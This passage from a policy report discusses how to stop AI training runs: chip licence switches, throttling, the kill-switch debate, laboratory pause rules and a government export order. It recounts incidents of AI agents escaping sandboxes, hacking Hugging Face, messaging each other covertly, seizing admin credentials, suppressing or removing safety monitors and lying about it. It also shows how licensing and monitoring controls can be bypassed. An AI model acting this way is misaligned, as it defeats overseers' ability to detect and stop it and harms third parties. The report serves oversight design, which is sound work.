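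Shorter licences would stop the run sooner but cause more accidental shutdowns. Suppose every chip renews its licence every *r* hours, and each renewal refills its allowance to *v* hours of work. When the authoriser starts refusing renewals, a chip that was about to renew has *v* − *r* hours left, and one that has just renewed has *v*. The chips therefore stop between *v* − *r* and *v* hours after the refusals begin. A breakdown of the licensing service also prevents renewals, so all the chips are certain to keep running only if it lasts no longer than *v* − *r* hours. With daily renewals and a three-day allowance, the cluster can run through a breakdown of up to 48 hours, and the chips stop 48 to 72 hours after refusals begin. If the allowance were short enough for the authoriser to stop every chip within an hour, an hour-long breakdown would stop them all too.

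A synchronous run might halt sooner, when the first chip used up its allowance, but an operator could restart it on the remaining chips. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so it lasts twice as long on a chip that works at half speed.

The design could be more useful for preventing restarts, because every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. If the operators cut the power and the authoriser refused new licences, the chips would stay unusable even after the electricity came back. The run could not be restarted by the recovery software, an electrician at the breaker or an AI system that had taken over the scheduler, because none of them can sign a licence. However, every routine reboot would also need the authoriser's approval, and parts of a large cluster fail many times a day.

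The blocks don't check what the chip is computing. Properly licensed chips running a dangerous model would keep receiving renewals until somebody told the authoriser to stop, particularly if a server approved them automatically. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or workloads, but leaves that to future work.

### Who can sign and who can refuse

Whoever holds the private key can override the switch by signing a licence for any chip that accepts that key. Petrie leaves open how the authoriser should decide, so the design does not distinguish an authorised bypass from a defeat by an official who signs without permission. A thief with a copy of the key could also sign licences. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it on chips already in use. Petrie recommends giving each batch of chips a different key to limit the damage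 from one theft, and keeping the keys in secure hardware under strict physical protection.

Losing the key would cause the opposite problem. If an attacker destroyed every copy, nobody could sign licences again, and the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup would also need guarding.

Petrie proposes that several independent parties sign together to avoid depending on one key holder. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, any *k* can keep the chips running over the objections of the rest, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the chips by refusing. If two of three must sign, any two parties can either keep the chips running or stop them. If all three must sign, any one can stop every chip by refusing, and nobody can overrule the refusal.

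The number of signatures required also affects security and reliability. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each party's key, and the thefts are independent. The chance of stealing at least two of the three keys is about 0.03%, and the chance of stealing all three is one in a million. But if each party also has a 1% chance of being unable to sign on a given day, a system that needs all three signatures fails on about 3% of days, while one that needs only two fails on about 0.03%. Licences that last several days would cover most of those gaps.

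Ansari describes a related proposal that would require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari rates shared control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness. Designers would still have to settle who belongs to the group, how it manages its keys, and what happens when a member does not respond. The last question is crucial for a dead man's switch, because one unresponsive government might stop everybody's chips if silence counts as refusal, while a government that lost contact would lose its veto if silence counts as consent.

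People without a key might tamper with the chip, exploit a flaw in its design, sabotage it during manufacture or break its cryptography. Ansari thinks that companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws, and that better-funded groups could also attack some chips physically. A state could take individual chips apart, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so sabotaging the design or manufacture is the more serious threat. Ansari concludes that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough if tampering costs more than obeying the rules and leaves traces inspectors can find, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials.

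Breaking the signature method could be as damaging as stealing every key. Petrie's main design relies on the widely used Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, and Petrie warns that quantum computers might be able to break common methods of this kind. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it is unknown whether these weaknesses affect signed licences.

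Engineers cannot update cryptography built into a circuit as they can in a web browser, so Petrie recommends that each chip include blocks with different algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers, and ideally some blocks with no cryptography. In one design without cryptography, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block specifies. Every licence reveals part of the secret, so these blocks would renew their licences monthly. Petrie estimates that even after five years, with about half the secret revealed, guessing a licence would take about a year.

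### Firmware, security modules and throttling

New circuits require new chips, but Petrie had earlier designed a version that owners could install as an update. That design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), puts the check into firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Each licence allows one specific chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in 5.8 days. The chip then halts until it finds another valid licence.

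Petrie thought that a basic version of the firmware might take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, and that chips could have it within a year. NVIDIA's documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. However, the firmware relies on existing hardware that was not built to resist an owner with physical access, whereas the later design has thousands of separate checks. Owners could also stockpile licences before a regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that an owner has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

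The firmware design also lets anyone with the manufacturer's signing key override the switch, because the chip accepts any firmware signed with that key and they could release a version without the licence check. Petrie would let manufacturers distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because they might want to avoid bad publicity from refusing customers.

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, made a broader proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Every data-centre AI chip would have a security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date and it has a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, if the rules require a licence. If somebody found a flaw in the firmware, users would have to install the correction to keep working. CNAS would begin with firmware on exported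 chips, then make tampering visible to inspectors, and later try to make the chips tamper-proof.

RAND proposed something similar in the same month. Ansari describes a scheme in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds location as a trigger, proposing chips that deactivate or limit themselves when moved to an unauthorised area. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as perfect security.

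In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton propose temporarily slowing a chip by restricting its internal memory. They argue that a full shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, so a ten-hour job would take up to 50 hours.

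The restrictions can also target specific kinds of work. Shrinking the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of the answer. Making the same cache respond more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on a modern GPU. These tests covered models answering requests, so they do not show how much a training run would slow down.

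Throttling needs either a detector on the chip or a signal from a trusted authority. Throttling takes effect much faster than a licence, but it isn't fail-safe in the same way, because the chip continues at full speed if somebody blocks the signal. Ma and Forzani are worried about an AI model with broad access to the computer it runs on, so they place the controls in circuits that software cannot reach. Petrie is mainly worried about people who have the chips.

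| Mechanism | Proposed by | Effect on the chip | If no message arrives | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences | Petrie, 2024 | Halts when its licensed clock cycles run out | It halts | Design for existing chips |
| Operating licences | CNAS, 2024 | A security module blocks it | It halts | Outline, with some parts in products |
| Security blocks | Petrie, 2025 | Thousands of circuits halt essential logic | It halts | Design on paper |
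| Throttling | Ma and Forzani, 2026 | Slows by up to 80% | It runs at full speed | Simulation |

### What exists and how long the rest would take

Many products contain parts of these mechanisms. CNAS points to iPhones, which block unauthorised applications, and to Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor under licence. NVIDIA's H100 has a secure start-up process, counters that record how much work it has done, and cryptographic keys that the manufacturer fuses into it. CNAS (2024) reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security demonstrated how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

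Turning these parts into an off-switch is harder because the owner of the chip may be the attacker. The H100's features mainly protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company's software, and don't protect the GPU from somebody who can take it apart. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that existing versions of the licensing technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

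CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security. Ansari cites another four years before enough of the chips in use would have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie warns that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to replace old ones. The firmware version could have arrived much sooner, but no chipmaker has announced one in the more than two years since Petrie proposed it.

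A few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require an off-switch in all of them. Ansari expects this to become harder as other countries, above all China, build up their own production, which is another drawback of waiting.

### The dispute over kill switches in hardware

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, asked for hardware kill switches at a conference in Santa Clara in September 2025. He said current safety software assumes people can pull the plug, and he wanted to make sure they can because "the models are really devious". According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he proposed real-time kill switches in the "orchestration fabric" of AI clusters, the systems that coordinate many chips. He also wanted sensors in the silicon to detect unusual patterns of computing and memory use, and protected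 areas of the chip to enforce safety policies. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* also describes the switches as part of the cluster.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. It calls building them in "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA argues that good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and that a kill switch is such a weakness. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It adds that smartphone owners can choose whether to use remote wiping, but chip owners could not remove a switch built into the hardware.

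NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. The comparison is only partly apt, because an operating licence lets its holder stop a computer but not necessarily read anything on it. The lesson about the risk of concentrating power in one place still applies.

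Supporters answer that a switch need not be secret or insecure. CNAS rejects hidden monitoring and "back doors", and proposes licences that owners know about, mainly for data-centre chips. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a reliable hardware control. The module lets iPhones and MacBooks run only legitimate operating systems, which deters theft while protecting the customer's privacy. Petrie answers the objection about single points of failure by proposing thousands of blocks, several kinds of cryptography and shared signing.

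These measures make it harder to keep a chip running without permission, but they do less to prevent an attacker from stopping chips that should be running. Destroying the keys or disabling the licensing service for long enough would stop every chip that depended on them, however many blocks each chip had. Requiring more signatures makes this worse, because an attacker needs to disable fewer signers. NVIDIA's objection is strongest for chips that serve hospitals or air-traffic control, and weaker for a cluster that only trains models, where an unwanted stop costs money but rarely endangers anyone.

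Ho and NVIDIA are also talking about different switches. NVIDIA objects mainly to controls that outsiders could use "without user knowledge and consent", while Ho wants laboratories to be able to stop their own clusters. Letting a laboratory hold the keys to its own chips would address the objection about consent, though attackers could still target the keys. Such a switch could help against a model that had compromised the laboratory's software, but not if the laboratory refused to stop.

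Foreign buyers may care more about who holds the keys than about how well the off-switches work. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that even close allies would dislike chips that Washington could turn off, and notes that American officials worry about Chinese control of cars and port cranes in the United States. Castro also expects the mechanisms to raise costs and drive customers to other suppliers. Ansari agrees that the main objection to remote disabling is political, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, cannot switch off reactors. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Sharing the keys among governments might reduce the distrust, but it is the least developed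 part of the proposal.

In *'Kill switch'*, a column on the dispute, Sharma (2026) could not point to any widely documented case in which a major chipmaker admitted to remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

### Tracking chips without switching them off

NVIDIA has since moved towards tracking its chips, but not disabling them. In December 2025, it introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers install to monitor their GPUs and that can show where each one is. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers could decline to install it.

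NVIDIA's tracking software has become less voluntary. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require some specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, NVIDIA can tell the authorities or refuse to sell the owner more, but the chip keeps working.

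The industry had also cast doubt on tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that prototypes of location checks were already working on H100s. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this. The dispute is a reason for some caution when an industry claims something is impossible, but it doesn't show that off-switches are feasible, because finding a chip is much easier than stopping one against its owner's will.

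The Chip Security Act would not require an off-switch. An earlier version told the Commerce Department to consider whether chips needed further mechanisms, including reduced performance or a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The version offered in June, in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, says that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Its examples are kill switches and geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. It does not forbid such mechanisms. The act's requirements also apply only to chips that go abroad, so they would not cover an American laboratory's domestic clusters.

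Congress is close to passing the bill. In November, the Senate's annual defence bill already contained it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip exports, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put all three measures in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both houses still have to pass that package.

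Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would be much closer to what CNAS and Petrie propose. If chipmakers started work on secure hardware that year and the estimates of five and a half to eight years are right, most chips in use would not have it until between 2032 and 2035. A firmware version could arrive earlier but would be easier for owners to remove.

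## How AI laboratories decide to stop a model

Chips that need a licence are years away, so for now someone in the laboratory decides when to stop a model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how such decisions can go wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives many of the times to the minute. The first warnings came nearly two months before anyone ended the tests.

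The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Many instead searched for the answers outside the test, which led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

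### The warnings before the break-in

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service for fetching software packages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test.

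The agents continued for another week, until their heavy use made Artifactory fail late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

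OpenAI had stopped a service but not the model. The responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The leaders of the response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it. The incident must have looked to those leaders like a software flaw, and fixing the flaw seemed enough to justify a restart.

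The intrusion at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so nobody there decided to let it continue. Hugging Face detected it itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

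### From the alert to the last checkpoint

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine in the research network. Three minutes before the stop began, an agent completed its assigned hacking task.

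After the runs ended, responders still had to remove what the agents had set up. In the early hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, shut down six sets of containers and disabled 311 message-board directories. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting again. That day, they found evidence linking the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Stopping the model took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using its family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. But the company stopped all training and inference (running a finished model) for the main model and its derivatives only on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which was receiving little traffic. The late discovery suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of running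 copies.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on the early warnings. The technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter article says they "should have". Outsiders can check only part of what OpenAI reported. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the advice of 27 June or the delay on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give its logs to members of Congress who had asked about the incident.

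### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). The system passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

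OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces the activity, and the present rule allows another 30 minutes before a pause, so up to an hour could pass even if everyone meets the targets. That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July. If the alert at 12:03 had paged the teams and they had followed the present rule, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

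OpenAI was not running its monitors on the July evaluations. It believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, which makes a test on the same incident easier to pass. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor.

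Some of the new rules were in force by the end of August 2026, while others were still plans:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | In force |
| Responders may end the experiments concerned | In force |
| Responders pause if they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes | In force |
| Automatic termination of evaluations if nobody answers a page | In development |
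| Tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task | In development |
| Defined rights to pause work, isolate systems and approve restoration | In preparation |
| Fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems | Long-term goal |

The halting tools would be most useful in a case like July's, when responders had to find the affected runs before they could stop them all. The rights to pause and restore also matter, because an engineer unsure whether they may stop an expensive run may wait for someone more senior. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had sections on responding to critical safety incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk, but after July the company concluded that it needed to define more clearly which teams must respond and who decides.

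### Pausing Astra and starting again

OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August because of test results, not an alarm. After testing the model over several days, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra, except those that already met stricter security requirements.

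Under OpenAI's internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model counts as critical if it can do either of two things without human help. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. The framework requires enough safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's commercial success, can accept or reject this advice when deciding whether to continue. They answer to the board, and a board committee oversees the process.

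Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause announced in August as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. The company told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made its new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI has also paused a model already in use inside the company, after incidents in which the model worked around an approval system through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company then rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions.

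OpenAI restarted its research one workload at a time and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. This standard was stricter than the one on 7 July, when evaluations resumed after responders had repaired one service. The announcement does not say who approved the restart.

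The same article confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical threshold, and described an automatic stop for the released model. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before continuing. For companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task simply stops. The review lets some customers override false alarms, but it also relies on them to recognise when the monitor was right to pause the task.

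### Two tests of the new rules

On 20 September, a research model in a training environment that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's record. The first outside reply came at 9:50, the monitoring system issued a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and somebody acknowledged it at 10:05. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. A person stopped it at 12:34, two hours after the 30-minute limit had expired.

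Detection had improved greatly since July, but the stop still took two and a half hours. Teknófilo reports confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. The automatic shutdown may have contributed to this, because people who expect a machine to act have less reason to act themselves. OpenAI's review also found that the monitors had given other signals too low a priority. In some cases they had classified an attempt to reach the outside as failed because no useful information came back, even though a request had got out.

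According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's second pause covered training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. Work would resume only after the company had confirmed that its fixes worked and had completed more tests in which attackers try to break through. OpenAI planned a fresh training run with further improvements to alignment, instead of continuing to train the model involved from its last checkpoint.

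Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that training has since resumed with no internet access for frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

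In two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, agents interfered with safety monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that suppressed a safety monitor's alerts during routine engineering work. The monitor kept recording problems, but no human received the alerts. In the other case, an agent removed the monitor from a system it was rebuilding and denied it when the user asked. Neither case got the top severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

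The 30-minute limit starts when someone is paged, so it offers no protection if nobody is paged. OpenAI has since instructed the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written argument that each category of workload has adequate monitoring, and to automatically terminate any workload without it. Monitoring would then work like an interlock, because losing the monitor would stop the run.

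### How likely does the danger have to be?

A simple rule is to pause when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of the pause, then a pause is worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 accelerators, a sudden stop cost $225,000 on average. If a real emergency would do $100 million of harm, the threshold is

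225,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.00225 = 0.225%,

or about one in 444. An engineer who wanted to let the run continue would have to be more than 99.775% sure that the alarm was false. OpenAI's requirement that responders "conclusively determine" this is therefore reasonable for a brief stop, even if nearly every alert turns out to be false.

Longer stops are harder to justify. If the chips stand idle at $300,000 an hour, the threshold rises quickly:

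| Length of the pause | Cost | Threshold if the harm is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and restart | $225,000 | 0.225% |
| With a ten-hour investigation | $3.2 million | 3.2% |
| Two weeks, with 85% of the chips' value recovered through other work | $15.3 million | 15.3% |
| Two weeks, with all the chips idle | $101 million | Never worthwhile |

In August, other models took up 85% of Astra's lost GPU use. Researchers had presumably chosen their most valuable work first, so the replacement work was probably worth somewhat less. Even so, a laboratory that can give its chips other work can pause one model for much longer at an acceptable loss. Based on these figures, it also seems sensible to decide in stages, stopping the model at once, when little is lost by doing so, and deciding about a longer pause after learning more.

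The rule can also show when it makes sense to investigate before pausing, as OpenAI allows its responders to do for 30 minutes. Suppose they have a chance *q* of clearing a false alarm in that time and never clear a real one by mistake. Waiting saves the cost of a stop if the alarm is false and they clear it, but allows extra harm *D* if it is real. Waiting is better if

(1 − *p*)*qC* > *pD*.

For example, if 1% of alarms are real and responders can clear 80% of the false ones, waiting half an hour saves an expected 0.99 × 0.8 × $225,000 = $178,200. Waiting is worthwhile only if a real emergency would do less than $17.8 million of extra harm in that time. An agent quietly cheating on a test would probably do less harm than that, but one already inside another company's systems might do more. The agents in July spread from one server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A single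 30-minute limit for every severe alert is easy to remember but too long for the worst cases.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that the same people bear the cost and the harm. In July, Hugging Face bore much of the harm, while OpenAI would have borne the cost of stopping the tests. If a laboratory expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits or lost trust, its own threshold rises from 0.225% to 2.25%. It would then ignore many alarms that others at risk would want it to act on.

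A single figure for *H* can hide a small chance of something much worse. If 99% of real emergencies do $10 million of harm and 1% do $10 billion, the average is about $110 million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the rare disaster. Nobody could estimate that share from experience, because a laboratory might have dozens of emergencies without a disaster. If the worst case is human extinction, as some researchers fear, a sum of money may not be able to represent it.

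The stop may also fail to prevent the harm. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.45%, because the laboratory takes the same loss from stopping but prevents half as much harm on average. On 19 July, the agents had taken the secrets and created accounts before anyone ended the runs. An earlier stop is more likely to work, but the laboratory has less evidence to act on.

The most important omission in the July case is probably that *p* depends on what the person deciding knows. If responders start with odds of one in 10,000 that a run is dangerous, and each warning is ten times as likely in a dangerous run as in a harmless one, the probability of danger is about 0.1% after one warning, 1% after two and 9% after three. Only the first figure is below the threshold of 0.225%, so three people who each know of one warning would let the run continue, while someone who knew of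 all three would stop it. The numbers are invented and the warnings may not have been independent, but this resembles what happened at OpenAI. One team saw the message board in May, responders saw it again in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage knew of neither.

### What other laboratories have committed to

According to OpenAI, its safety, security and research teams can pause a run after a severe alert, and its leadership can hold back a model that needs stronger safeguards. The company has published less about who may restart a run. It regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, and it is adding automated tests of its detection systems. These exercises test containment and detection, but testing the stop would require ending a live run on purpose, preferably without warning the people on duty. The failure on 20 September, when detection worked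 but the stop did not, is a good reason to hold such drills.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic objected to pausing alone, because a careful laboratory could lose its lead while less careful competitors carried on, and the pause might do little to reduce the overall danger. This argument is stronger against pausing for months than against stopping a run for an afternoon, which hardly affects a company's position.

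Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. That claim is hard to accept, because TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Even a laboratory with good guardrails needs to decide who stops a run when they fail.

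Axios also reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that all the frontier companies had chosen the milder word "pacing" and signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Supporting slower development in general is different from having a procedure for halting a training run. The letter is not evidence either way about who at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceXAI may halt a run, who may restart it, or whether these companies practise halting one.

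Sometimes another company decides to stop a model. OpenAI describes an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake and a model attacked a real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the evaluations itself. Laboratories that use outside testers therefore need to agree with them beforehand on who can end a test and how quickly the tester must report it.

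In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risks. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, although for now OpenAI itself decides what is unacceptable.

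## When a government orders the shutdown

A government would have few clear ways to stop a model it thought too dangerous to run if the laboratory disagreed. The United States has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 the federal government used an export control to force two of Anthropic's models out of use. Several bills would create a more direct power to stop a model.

### The export order of June 2026

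At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5, its most advanced model, and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

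The directive led to a general shutdown, although CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it did not order one. Anthropic presumably cut off all users because it could not reliably tell which ones were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

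According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but a company can't fix the problem or challenge the evidence if it doesn't know what the government is worried about.

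In late June the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the directive.

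The episode shows that a legal order can take a model away from the public within hours. It is much weaker evidence about stopping a training cluster, because the directive restricted who could use two finished models, and Anthropic kept the weights and could use the chips for other work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act also saw the events of June as a reason to legislate. Congressman Ted Lieu's office said the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

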